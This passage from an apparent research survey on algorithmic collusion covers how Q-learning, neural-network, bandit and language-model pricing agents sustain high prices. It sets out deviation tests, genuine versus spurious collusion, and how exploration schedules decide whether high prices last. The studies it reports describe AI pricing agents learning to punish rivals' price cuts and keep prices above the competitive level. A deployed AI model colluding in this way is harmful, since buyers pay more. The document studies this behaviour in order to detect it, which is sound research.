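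### What an observer would conclude at each stopping point

If Calvano and colleagues had stopped after 300 periods, they would have measured a Δ of about 0.50 whatever the agents went on to learn. Judging by profit alone, they would have reported substantial collusion. But the individual prices would have been scattered evenly between 1.43 and 1.97, and a forced price cut would have had no effect on what the rival did next.

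Language models do not begin by picking prices at random, so random early pricing does not explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues found after 300 periods. But an average over the last 50 periods does not show whether prices were still changing. If agents alternate between calm stretches and price wars, as some did in Han and colleagues' study, the average also depends on which phase the run ends in.

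Stopping the Q-learning agents at period 10,000 would hardly be better than stopping them at 300. Even if they had already learned to charge the monopoly price whenever they were not exploring, Δ would be only 0.04 higher than if they had learned to compete.

At period 100,000, an observer could easily make the opposite mistake and predict competitive prices. Profits have been falling since the start because the agents make fewer and fewer random choices, and the observer might assume that this trend will continue. Frick's agents, which learn faster than Q-learning agents, showed a similar fall and rise within 50,000 periods, so the dip isn't specific to one exploration schedule. Comparing profits with the benchmark would prevent this mistake, but at this stage it could not distinguish early collusion from a sensible response to a rival that still chooses mostly at random.

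By period 500,000 the benchmark has dropped to 0.02, so a high Δ must come almost entirely from prices that the agents did not choose at random. An observer could now say with some confidence that the agents had learned to price above the competitive level, but it would be too early to say what prices they would settle on, because each agent's rival still makes one choice in seven at random.

At one million periods, Δ almost directly measures the prices agents set when they are not choosing at random. But each agent will make about 4,500 more random choices before period 2.1 million, and these can still change how it responds to a price cut. An observer who stopped here would therefore know more about the agents' prices than about what keeps those prices high.

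The result of forcing an agent to cut its price also depends on when the test is run. Frick ran it at several points during training and found that the cut was unprofitable in about 41 per cent of cases at period 10,000, 29 per cent at 30,000 and 36 per cent at 50,000. The share was highest at the first checkpoint, when prices were still close to the Bertrand–Nash level and there was little collusion to protect. A firm near that level gains very little by changing its price, so even a mild response from the rival can make the change unprofitable.

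## How can collusion be told apart from a failure to learn?

Suppose two Q-learning agents have settled at 1.78, the most common price in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Either agent could earn more in the next period by charging about 1.60. If neither does, they may have learned that a cut would cost them more than it brings in, or they may never have learned that a cut would be profitable. Only the first case is collusion in the strict sense. Since prices are the same in both cases, researchers force one agent to cut its price and watch what follows.

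### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues used a deviation test. They let each pair of agents settle, then overrode one agent for one period, making it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period against its rival's settled price. The rival chose its own price as usual. From the next period on, both agents followed their Q-tables. If a pair's prices cycled, Calvano and colleagues repeated the test from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

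To see whether the cut paid, one compares the agent's profits with those it would have earned without the cut:

$$G=\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\tau-1}\left(\pi_\tau^{\text{cut}}-\pi_\tau^{\text{no cut}}\right)$$

Here τ counts periods from the cut onwards and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. If G is negative, the cut was a mistake.

The table follows a pair of pricing agents that had settled at a price of 1.78. The prices in period 2 come from the average reactions that Calvano and colleagues list in their online appendix, and the profits come from the demand formula.

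| Period | Agent forced to cut | Rival | Profit of the agent that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 0.253 |

The agent gains 0.032 in period 1 and loses more than twice that in period 2. Prices then climb back gradually, so it keeps losing for several more periods. On average, this price cut lowered discounted profits by about 3 per cent, or roughly 0.19, six times the gain in period 1.

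Other price cuts had similar results. Calvano and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of them were unprofitable, that they typically cost the agent that made them 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits, and that prices were mostly back to their old level after five to seven periods. Their appendix gives somewhat lower shares, 93.6 per cent in one table and 91.6 in another, but those tables cover all sessions, whereas the 95 per cent seems to come only from pairs with constant prices. Price wars lasted longer with more firms, about 12 periods with three and 18 with four, and close to 90 per cent of cuts were still unprofitable.

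The price wars were fairly mild. Prices stayed above the Bertrand–Nash level of 1.47, and no pair learned to punish a cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent that sometimes picks prices at random will eventually undercut its rival by accident, and a pair that responded with a permanent price war would stay in it until further random choices ended it. The agents' strategies led back to the settled prices from almost every situation, and in 92 per cent of sessions they did so from all 225.

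### Is the low price a punishment?

A firm may also lower its price after a rival's cut simply because its own best price has fallen. As noted earlier, a firm in this market that cares only about the current period lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of its rival's price cut.

Small price cuts help to distinguish collusion from a failure to learn. When Calvano and colleagues forced an agent to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, a short-sighted rival would have cut its own by less than 0.02. The rival actually cut its price by 0.23, to about 1.55. The first agent went down to about 1.55 as well, far below the price forced on it. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting. If the agents had merely been drifting back to the price they had settled on, prices would have risen from 1.74 straight away. The first agent also made its further cut before it had seen any reaction from its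 rival, which makes sense if it had learned to expect one.

Such a strategy can be very simple. In a stylised market where the agents' learned strategies can be interpreted, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learning agents had learned "win-stay lose-shift", which means keeping a price after a good result and changing it after a bad one. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low, and one of two such agents cuts from high to low. The cut pays off, so that agent stays low, while its rival does badly and switches to low. Both now do badly, so after this one-period price war they both return to the high price.

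The word "punishment" still needs care, because Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises set off price wars too. Some of their agents settled on outcomes worse than the Bertrand–Nash one and penalised any move away from them. Such outcomes would not be called collusive, yet these agents would react to a forced price change much as colluding agents do. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that many textbook strategies also punish price rises, so the collusion is still real, but they admit that it is puzzling for agents to learn this by trial and error.

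One possible explanation is that the agents fall back on a default price whenever something unusual happens. In the appendix to the 2020 paper, the rival's average reply to a cut was mostly between 1.5 and 1.6, whether the pair had settled at 1.66 or at 1.93. That is close to 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks at random, and the agents would have learned that price early on. But this can hardly be the full explanation, because by the rough count given earlier, each agent tries every alternative to its settled price on the order of a thousand times, which gives its rival plenty of practice replying to a single cut. And wherever the reply comes from, the agent that cuts its price loses money and has had many chances to learn this.

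*Artificial Collusion* raises the more basic objection that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut as collusive ones. In a version of the market with only two prices, it traces a substantial share of the high prices to pairs of agents that had not reached a collusive equilibrium. Both agents need to be tested, because one agent's cuts may set off a price war while the other could undercut without retaliation but has not learned to.

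Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that agents can also learn to punish themselves. An agent's own low price leads it into a spell of low prices, regardless of what its rival does. An investigator who only checked whether each program reacts to its competitor's past prices would miss this. A deviation test would detect the lost profit, provided that it compares profits and doesn't just look for a reaction from the rival.

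### Looking for missed profits

A deviation test forces an agent to charge one price for one period. Q-tables allow a fuller test because the rival's table contains its complete strategy. If that strategy is held fixed, the agent faces an unchanging problem, and one can calculate the true value of every price in every situation. The agent's best strategy may involve a price rise or several cuts in a row, which a single forced cut would never reveal.

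Both agents were playing best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of its profit. If prices were high because agents had overlooked profitable cuts, pairs that had overlooked nothing should charge less. But Calvano and colleagues found almost the same profit gain in the sessions with mutual best replies (85.4 per cent) as overall (84.9 per cent). This is probably better evidence of collusion than the price wars, since it doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reactions.

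However, this check covers only the situations that a pair reaches once it has settled. The agents almost never played best replies in all 225 situations, and their average loss across those situations was 1.8 per cent. In theory, a threat works only if carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest, and these agents' threats often don't quite meet that condition. The threats may still deter price cuts, because a Q-learning agent learns only from what happened the last few times it cut its price, whether or not the threat is credible.

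The tests don't always point to collusion. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues had an additional firm enter and leave the market at random, staying for about 1,000 periods at a time. The profit gain was still 58 per cent, but 57 per cent of forced price cuts were profitable and rivals hardly changed their prices in response. Punishment therefore seems to have had little to do with the high profits, although the profits alone might have suggested a weaker form of the same collusion.

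Another check is to make collusion impossible and see whether prices come down. Agents without memory cannot punish anyone, and in that experiment their profit gain was 18.5 per cent, against about 12 per cent that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. Agents that put little weight on the future had a similarly low profit gain.

The same kind of check gave the opposite result in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), where agents kept output low even when they had no means of punishing each other. Waltman and Kaymak presented this as a strength of Q-learning, which they saw as one of the few learning models that could explain collusion in such settings. If they had simulated only patient agents with a memory, nobody would have had reason to doubt that those agents were colluding.

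### Genuine and spurious collusion

In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if agents keep their prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a cut, and spurious if prices stay high only because the agents are missing an opportunity to earn more.

They wanted to know why some Q-learning agents end up in the second group, and suspected that the cause was how the agents explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices among agents that had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Those agents never chose prices at random. They used optimistic initialisation, which means they started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. Any price they tried then earned less than its estimate, so they moved on to another.

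Calvano and colleagues compared optimistic starting values with random exploration in a market where the two products are identical, a unit costs 1 and customers pay up to 2. Agents without memory should end up just above cost. With random exploration, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price they could choose, but with optimistic starting values they settled at much higher prices. The same difference appeared among agents that had a memory but put almost no weight on future profits.

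An agent can get stuck at one price even when a lower price would earn more. Suppose an agent cares only about current profit, has a learning rate of 0.3 and initially estimates that every price will earn 1.5. It charges 1.60 four times while its rival happens to be cheaper, sells nothing, and lowers its estimate for 1.60 to 0.36. Later both agents arrive at 1.90 and share the market, earning 0.45 each. Charging 1.60 would now win every customer and earn 0.60, but the agent always picks the price with the highest estimate, and 0.36 is less than 0.45, so it never tries 1.60 again. If it explored at random, two tries at 1.60 would raise that estimate to 0.48, and the agent would start undercutting.

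The results of the deviation tests were consistent with this account. Patient agents that had a memory and had explored at random earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished price cuts. Agents that had optimistic starting values and lacked either memory or patience did not punish them. Calvano and colleagues also expect spurious collusion to be rarer among programs that update many estimates at once or, like Frick's, learn a pricing rule directly.

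Even when agents explore at random, their collusion may not be genuine if they stop exploring too soon. Calvano and colleagues suspect that Waltman and Kaymak's agents, which chose at random at first, stopped doing so too quickly to learn properly.

### What one can learn about language models

A language model has no table that shows its strategy, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs of reward and punishment in the prices their agents charged and the plans the agents wrote.

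For the prices, they estimated how each agent's price depends on both firms' prices one period earlier:

$$p_{i}^{t}=\text{constant}+\gamma\,p_{i}^{t-1}+\theta\,p_{\text{rival}}^{t-1}+\text{error}$$

Each agent in each run has its own constant, so the estimates reflect movements around an agent's usual price. A positive θ means an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, and a large γ means such changes persist. Fish and colleagues used periods 101 to 300 of 42 runs. In half of the runs, the prompt stressed long-run profit, and in the other half it mentioned that undercutting increases sales. The first prompt produced higher prices.

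| | Prompt stressing profit | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last price (θ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |

If a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt would charge about 0.01 less in the next period, then about 0.005 less, and so on. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under the prompt that led to higher prices.

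The reaction is very weak, however. In this market, a firm with no thought for the future would lower its price by at least 0.29 for each unit its rival cut, nearly three times the observed reaction. Even with lingering effects included, the total for the first prompt is only about 0.20. Punishment isn't needed to explain these numbers, but they don't rule it out, because a threat that deters price cuts is never carried out. The agents may have been ready to respond harshly to a deep cut that nobody made, and as Fish and colleagues point out, price data contain only what happened.

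Their second experiment tests how the agents' reasoning affects their prices. They went back to periods 2 to 13 of each simulation run, replaced an agent's written plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another point in the experiment, and deleted the agent's other notes. Over 3,024 such replacements, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it was 0.038 lower. They put each effect at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, though 4 per cent is closer.

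Deleting the notes might have changed prices by itself, but that cannot explain why one set of sentences raised prices and the other lowered them. The plans therefore evidently influence the price. The price-war sentences had a larger effect under the undercutting prompt (0.058 compared with 0.020), perhaps because agents with the other prompt already tended to avoid price wars.

But they rarely said so. Only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. An agent's fear of a price war can also be mistaken. If its rival would have ignored a price cut, the agent is giving up profit because of a false belief, which would be spurious collusion in the 2023 paper's terms. To find out, one would have to force a cut and see how the rival responds. This is possible with language models, but it takes many repetitions because their answers vary. One also has to choose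 a discount factor for comparing profits, since the wording in the main prompts is only "the long run".

### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that there is a third possibility besides agents that punish and agents that miss an opportunity.

In the simplest market, production costs nothing, the buyer pays at most 1, and the cheaper of two sellers makes the sale. Competition would push the price almost to zero. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over a long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller draws its price from a fixed distribution in every period and ignores what the first one does, so it can't punish the first seller.

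Suppose the second seller draws its prices so that the chance of exceeding any price x between 0.37 and 1 is 0.37/x. If the first seller charges x, it makes a sale with that probability and earns x × 0.37/x, or 0.37 on average. This is the same for every x because a lower price raises the chance of a sale in exact proportion. With a slight adjustment to the distribution, a price just below 1 becomes the best choice, and the first seller's algorithm learns to charge it. The first seller then makes 37 per cent of the sales at nearly the monopoly price, and the second makes the rest at an average price of 0.58. Both earn about 0.37, and buyers pay 0.74 on average. This agrees with the figure that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained numerically, though their proofs guarantee only a smaller share of the monopoly price.

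A deviation test on the first seller would find nothing, because its rival would not react to a price cut and the cut would not raise the first seller's profit. The second seller has no better option either, if the first uses a somewhat stricter kind of no-regret algorithm. For example, if the second seller always charged just under 1, the first would learn to undercut it. Any sensible pricing program learns in this way, so a rule against threats could hardly forbid it, though one could argue that the willingness to learn is a sort of threat.

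It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The result needs one seller to commit to its algorithm and the other to take advantage of that, although the second seller can do so with any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices in this market fall to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms. Still, a regulator who finds no retaliation cannot conclude that buyers are getting a competitive price.

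### Testing agents that have not settled

Calvano and colleagues applied the test after the agents had finished learning. In an unfinished run, prices may be moving anyway, and that movement is easily mistaken for a response to the cut. If two agents' prices are falling by 0.01 per period, a rival that charges 0.05 less five periods after a forced cut may not have reacted to it. Researchers can check by copying the simulation just before the cut, running one copy with the cut and one without, and comparing the rival's prices.

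The test also has to continue for long enough after a forced price cut. A well-chosen cut always raises the firm's profit in the period when it happens, and in the worked example above the loss appeared only in the following period. With four firms, price wars lasted 18 periods on average, so a cut forced ten periods before the end of a run could look more profitable than it was.

Exploration also makes the test harder to interpret. At period 500,000 of the main experiment, each of the two Q-learning agents still makes 14 per cent of its choices at random, so the chance that six periods pass without a random choice by either is about 16 per cent. The agents can therefore seldom complete a price war and return to their old prices without another disturbance. Switching exploration off for the test produces an orderly recovery that they have rarely been through.

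The meaning of a profitable forced cut depends on whether the agents are still exploring. If they have stopped, like the agent stuck at 1.90, they may never discover the cut. If they still try other prices, they will probably find it, and then either prices fall or the rival learns to retaliate.

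## Can high prices disappear if the agents run for longer?

In some markets, learning agents may charge high prices for hundreds of thousands of periods and still end up competing, so a short test can overstate collusion as well as miss it. In other markets, similar agents keep their prices high forever. The outcome depends largely on whether the agents keep trying other prices.

### Standard programs that come down slowly

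Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, including each program with a copy of itself, which gave 28 markets. In each market, two firms sold an identical product that cost 0.10 to make. The cheaper firm served every customer, and nobody would pay more than 0.36. Because the firms could choose from only 21 prices, prices up to 0.126 counted as competitive. Each market was run ten times, and each run lasted 10 million periods.

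Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 of the 28 markets. How long this took depended on what the programs could learn from each period. Full-information learners use the rival's price to work out what every price on the grid would have earned. Bandit learners see only the profit from the price they charged. Bichler and colleagues group the bandit learners with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

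| Programs in the market | Time until prices settled at the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two full-information learners | Within 10,000 periods |
| One full-information learner | Median of 50,000 periods |
| Bandit or reinforcement learners only | Median of about 640,000 periods |

Two copies of a bandit method called BM-RM needed about 4 million periods. The range mentioned earlier goes up to 10 million periods, which is also the length of the runs.

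Much of the early pricing is random. Exp3, another of the bandit learners, picks a price at random with a probability that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. With 21 prices, the formula gives a probability of 35 per cent at period 300, 14 per cent at period 2,000 and under 1 per cent at period 640,000. A test of 300 periods would find prices well above cost, but those prices would be a poor guide to where the market was heading.

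For some of these programs, high prices are certain to fall. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, proved that "mean-based" programs reach the Bertrand–Nash price or one next to it, both with identical products and with logit demand. A mean-based program, such as Exp3, almost never picks a price whose average profit so far is clearly below that of another price. With identical products, the highest price on the grid is never the best reply to anything a rival might do, so both programs learn to avoid it. The next-highest price is then never the best reply either, so they learn to avoid that too, and so on down the grid.

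Prices in three markets were still above the competitive level after 10 million periods. Two copies of a program called UCB charged 0.343, close to the ceiling of 0.36. Prices ended at 0.166 when UCB competed against PPO, and at 0.219 when PPO competed against weighted fictitious play, which best-responds to a running average of its rival's prices.

UCB picks the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. It makes no random choices, so two copies can end up trying the same prices at the same time. Each then learns how much a price earns when its rival charges it too, and the highest price earns the most under that condition. Running the agents for longer may not lower prices, because the copies may also return to neglected prices together. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that prices fell quickly when UCB competed with a different bandit program,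 but the market with PPO shows that mixing programs doesn't always work. It is unclear whether the two markets with PPO would have become competitive after period 10 million.

### Why agents without memory must eventually compete

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026), Xu and Zhao studied Q-learning, which was not among the seven programs. Their agents do not remember past prices. Each agent keeps one value estimate for each price and cannot punish a rival for undercutting it. Xu and Zhao proved that two of these agents selling an identical product spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run, provided that they keep exploring but do so only rarely.

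Suppose the product costs nothing to make, buyers pay up to 1, the lowest allowed price is 0.10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Two agents that both charge 0.80 share the market and earn 0.40 each per period, which has a discounted value of 4.0 if it continues forever. If neither agent explores and neither has a higher value estimate for any other price, both will charge 0.80 forever. The same is true of any other shared price.

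Exploration moves the agents away from 0.80. An agent that happens to try 0.78 wins the whole market and earns 0.78, so its estimate for 0.78 rises. After enough such trials, it switches to 0.78. Its rival now sells nothing at 0.80, lowers its estimate for that price and eventually moves to another one. If the new price is below 0.78, the first agent loses its customers.

A single random choice can't move the agents away from the competitive price of 0.10. At that price, each agent earns 0.05 per period, a discounted total of 0.5. An agent that tries a higher price alone sells nothing, so its estimate for that price is pulled towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is still below 0.5. The agents can discover that a higher price earns more only if both try one in the same period. If each explores once in 1,000 periods, this happens about once in a million periods. As exploration becomes rarer,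 leaving the competitive price becomes even less likely relative to leaving a high price, because it takes two random choices at once, while leaving a high price takes one at a time.

### Why the fall can take so long

Prices do not fall steadily, because agents overestimate the value of charging low prices. If an agent that normally charges 0.80 tries 0.20, it earns 0.20, and its estimate of the value of charging 0.20 moves towards 0.20 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.8. That is the correct value of charging 0.20 once and then going back to 0.80, but charging 0.20 in every period is worth at most 2.0.

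The overestimate for low prices matters when a rival undercuts the agent and the agent's estimate for 0.80 drops. The agent may then jump to 0.20, earn little there and move back up. If its rival does the same, they can meet again at a high price. By then their estimates have changed, because an agent abandons a price only after its estimate for that price has fallen. Each round therefore removes some of the overestimate, though later random trials of the same low prices put some of it back.

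Xu and Zhao show where the overestimate comes from by splitting the learning step in two:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+\alpha(1-\delta)\left[\frac{\pi}{1-\delta}-Q\right]+\alpha\delta\left[Q_{\max}-Q\right]$$

The first bracket moves the estimate towards what the price would be worth if it earned the same profit for ever. The second moves it towards the highest estimate in the table, however little the price has just earned. The second bracket is zero for the price that the agent currently prefers. For a price it tries at random, the second bracket has δ/(1 − δ) times the weight of the first. This ratio is 1 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 19 at 0.95.

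The agents therefore move towards the competitive price and away from it more or less at random. Xu and Zhao approximate this as a random walk of L steps, in which each random choice moves the market one step forward with probability p and one step back with probability q. The expected number of random choices needed to reach the end is

$$H=\frac{1}{d}\left[L-\frac{q}{d}\left(1-r^{L}\right)\right]$$

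where d = p − q and r = q/p, as long as p and q differ. The table gives two examples with made-up probabilities.

| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward 0.3, back 0.2 | 180 | 380 |
| Forward 0.2, back 0.3 | about 99,500 | about 332 million |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the distance when forward steps are more likely, but exponentially when backward steps are more likely. Xu and Zhao fitted this model to simulations with 100 prices and found that backward steps were almost always more likely when both agents explored at random.

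A higher discount factor weakens the first part of the learning step, so the agents need more steps, and strengthens the second part, so more of those steps go backwards. The distance they have to cover also grows at an increasing rate as the discount factor approaches 1. The time to reach the competitive price therefore grows super-exponentially, meaning faster than any fixed exponential rate.

Xu and Zhao tested this explanation by preventing at least one agent from trying unprofitable prices. Forward steps then became more likely, and prices reached the competitive level in a manageable time. They also found that a lower learning rate does not always slow the fall in prices. At a discount factor of 0.75, as the learning rate was lowered, the fall first took longer, then much less time, then longer again.

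These results weaken one argument that pricing agents collude, namely that their prices rise with the discount factor, as the theory of punishment predicts. Agents without memory can't punish, but their high prices also last longer when the discount factor is higher.

### Why some agents without memory come down quickly

Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of only 18.5 per cent for agents without memory. This seems to conflict with Xu and Zhao, who would expect prices to fall very slowly at a discount factor as high as 0.95.

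The most likely explanation is that Calvano and colleagues' agents explored far more often than Xu and Zhao's. Under the exploration schedule of Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices. An agent without memory has only 15 entries to fill, one for each price, so it tries each price at random about 17,000 times. Xu and Zhao set the exploration rate at one in 10 billion so that their agents always settle between one random choice and the next.

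Frequent exploration keeps all the estimates up to date, so the second part of the learning step inflates them all by about the same amount. This doesn't change their order, and the agent prefers whichever price has recently earned the most. Two such agents can get close to the competitive price while they are still exploring heavily. By the time exploration fades, a single random choice is unlikely to move them off the price they have reached.

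Calvano and colleagues also used a different market, with logit demand. This can hardly be the main reason for the different results, because prices again fell almost to cost when they later simulated agents without memory that sold identical products and explored at random. But Xu and Zhao cite a study by Lambin with fading exploration in which agents without memory kept prices above the competitive level, particularly when the discount factor was high.

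### High prices that come and go

High prices may also neither settle nor disappear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) had two Q-learning agents without memory play a simple game of cooperation. Each agent has two dollars and either keeps them or puts them in a common pool, which is multiplied by g, a number between 1 and 2, and shared equally. An agent always earns more by keeping its money, much as a firm gains by undercutting, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does.

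At g = 1.8, each agent earns 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if both keep their money. If only one contributes, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. While both contribute, one agent occasionally tries keeping its money and earns 3.8, so its estimate for keeping rises until it switches. The other agent now earns only 1.8 and soon switches too. Both then earn 2, and their estimates for keeping drop quickly because they keep their money in almost every period. They seldom try contributing, so their estimates for it stay close to the old, high level. Before long contributing looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

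Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each one's profit depends on what both do, so their mistakes become correlated. When g was high, the cycles were still going in the last 20,000 periods of simulations that ran for 100,000 periods with 10 per cent exploration. An observer who stopped the run during a cooperative phase would see something like stable collusion, although neither agent was punishing the other.

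They analysed a continuous-time version of the game in which both agents start with the same estimates. Cooperation can persist there only if the exploration rate is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

The exploration rate needed to end the cycles is 18 per cent at g = 1.2 and 67 per cent at g = 1.8, so it rises as the gain from keeping the money shrinks. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the analysis numerically to agents that explore at different rates. The coupling disappears if agents update all their estimates at the same speed. This fits the quick fall in prices among the full-information learners of Bichler and colleagues, which update their estimate for every price in every period.

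Xu and Zhao doubt that the cycles last. The continuous-time version assumes that each update is vanishingly small, and in it two agents that start out the same stay the same. In a simulation, chance makes them differ, and once they differ enough to fall into mutual defection, they rarely get out. Xu and Zhao lowered the exploration rate from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent and lengthened the runs in proportion, from 100,000 periods to 1 billion. For g up to 1.6, cooperation became less common, the opposite of what the continuous-time theory predicts. With a learning rate of 0.005, agents eventually stopped cooperating even at g = 1.87. At least some of the cycles in shorter runs are therefore probably temporary.

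### What happens when exploration stops

Agents can discover that undercutting is profitable only if they try it. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to batteries, and found that they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that this may be due to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, because the programs settle before they have learned enough about the alternatives. High prices that appear quickly therefore don't necessarily show that the agents are capable. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated programs exploited the ones that seemed to collude, which would be difficult if the exploited programs punished undercutting effectively.

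If exploration ends while prices are high, they can stay high permanently. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved this for Q-learning agents that remember the previous period's prices. Their agents explore until a fixed deadline and from then on always charge the price with the highest estimate. Every firm charges the same high price for ever if two conditions hold for each of them at the deadline:

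- The high price has the highest estimate, both after the last prices before the deadline and after a period in which every firm charged the high price.
- After a period in which every firm charged the high price, no other price has an estimate above the value of earning the high-price profit for ever.

In the standard test market, that value is 6.75 at the monopoly price of 1.92. Suppose an agent's estimate is 6.5 for charging 1.92 again and at most 6.4 for any other price. It charges 1.92, its estimate for that price rises towards 6.75, and it never has a reason to change. The second condition is needed because estimates can start too high. If the agent's estimate were 8.0 for 1.92 and 7.5 for 1.66, the estimate for 1.92 would fall towards 6.75, and the agent would switch to 1.66 once it dropped below 7.5.

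Both conditions can hold even when undercutting would be profitable. If the rival would keep charging 1.92 regardless, an agent could earn 0.412 per period by charging 1.66, which is worth 8.23. But the agent no longer tries 1.66, so it never corrects its estimate of what that price would earn. Such collusion would be spurious. The conditions can also hold because the agents have learned to punish price cuts, so we cannot tell from permanence alone whether collusion is spurious or sustained by punishment.

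Chica and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the probability that agents with an initially empty table lock in the high price:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-y_{i,t}/\lambda_t}}$$

Here T is the deadline, n is the number of firms and m is the number of other prices. λ measures how random the choices are, and y is a lower bound on the estimate a firm has built up for the high price by charging it in every period so far. The bound comes from a single path, on which every firm happens to choose the high price in every exploration period and so never undercuts.

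That path is extremely unlikely. Since y is zero in the first two periods, the bound can be at most 1/(m + 1)²ⁿ, or about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15 prices. If all prices stayed about equally likely for ten periods, the bound would be around 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Many other paths can lead to the same result, so the true probability may be far higher. The theorem proves that permanent high prices are possible, but not that they are common. The same reasoning shows that agents can also settle permanently on the competitive price, as long as it yields a profit.

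The results of Xu and Zhao and of Chica and colleagues are therefore compatible. The two studies differ in the agents' memory and in how many random choices the agents have left.

| Exploration | Random choices per agent | What happens to high prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Can become permanent at any price the agents share |
| Fading as e^(−βt), with β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ | About 250,000 | Can change while exploration lasts, then lock in |
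| Constant but rare | No limit | Eventually disappear if the agents have no memory and sell identical products |

Chica and colleagues show that their result also holds without a fixed deadline for exploration if random choices die out fast enough, as they do in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. On the schedule in the table, an agent's last random choice is expected around period 3 million. A researcher who then ran the simulation for another 10 million periods would learn almost nothing about whether the high prices were a mistake. To find out, the researcher would have to make the agents explore again, or slow the decline in exploration from the start.

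Even more exploration might not bring prices down for agents with memory. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain stayed high on every exploration schedule they tested. If too little exploration were the only cause of the high prices, one would expect prices to fall as the agents explored more. Xu and Zhao's proof does not cover agents with memory, because a rival that remembers a price cut can make it unprofitable. Chica and colleagues leave unlimited exploration to future work, so it remains open whether Q-learning agents with memory would keep colluding if they never stopped exploring.

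## Do more advanced learning algorithms collude sooner?

Calvano and colleagues suspected that programs more sophisticated than Q-learning would collude faster, and some do. Agents that learn with neural networks have since reached high prices in tens of thousands of periods. But they have colluded less reliably than Q-learning agents, and some methods that learn even faster end up at competitive prices.

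### Learning about many prices at once

When a Q-learning agent tries 1.66 after both firms charged 1.93, it corrects one entry in its table. A neural network instead uses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the last prices into an estimate for each price the agent might charge next. Correcting the estimate for 1.66 changes the weights, which also shifts the estimates for 1.62 and 1.70 and for similar situations. Since neighbouring prices earn similar profits, most of these shifts make the estimates more accurate, but some can make them less accurate.

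Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network in the standard test market, a method called deep Q-learning. The network had 1,647 weights, compared with 3,375 entries in the table. A third firm would add only 32 weights to the network but make the table 15 times as large. The agents also stored their last 5,000 periods in a replay buffer and learned from a random sample of them every period, so they could use the same experience many times.

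The prices set by Hettich's neural-network agents fell at first and began to rise after about 20,000 periods. At the end of runs of 100,000 periods, their profit gain was 63 per cent. Hettich's Q-learning agents reached 67 per cent in runs of a million periods, so the neural-network agents colluded nearly as much in a tenth of the time.

Some of this speed comes from the exploration schedule. Hettich always reduced the share of random choices to 1.5 per cent halfway through a run, so exploration faded ten times faster in the shorter runs. At period 20,000, about 19 per cent of choices were random, a level that the main schedule of Calvano and colleagues reaches only around period 420,000. A table could hardly have learned under the faster schedule, because each entry would have received about one purely random visit by the formula used earlier, compared with 12 in a run of a million periods.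 A network can learn from fewer trials because each one also improves its estimates for similar prices.

Hettich tested for punishment by forcing one agent down to the Bertrand–Nash price of 1.47 for one period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both were nearly back at their old prices after five periods. However, 1.47 is not the most profitable price to cut to. If both agents had been charging 1.67, which gives a profit gain of 63 per cent, a cut to 1.47 would have earned an extra 0.004 in that period and a cut to 1.56 an extra 0.013, so a punishment that deters a cut to 1.47 may not deter a cut to 1.56.

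### How soft actor-critic agents learn

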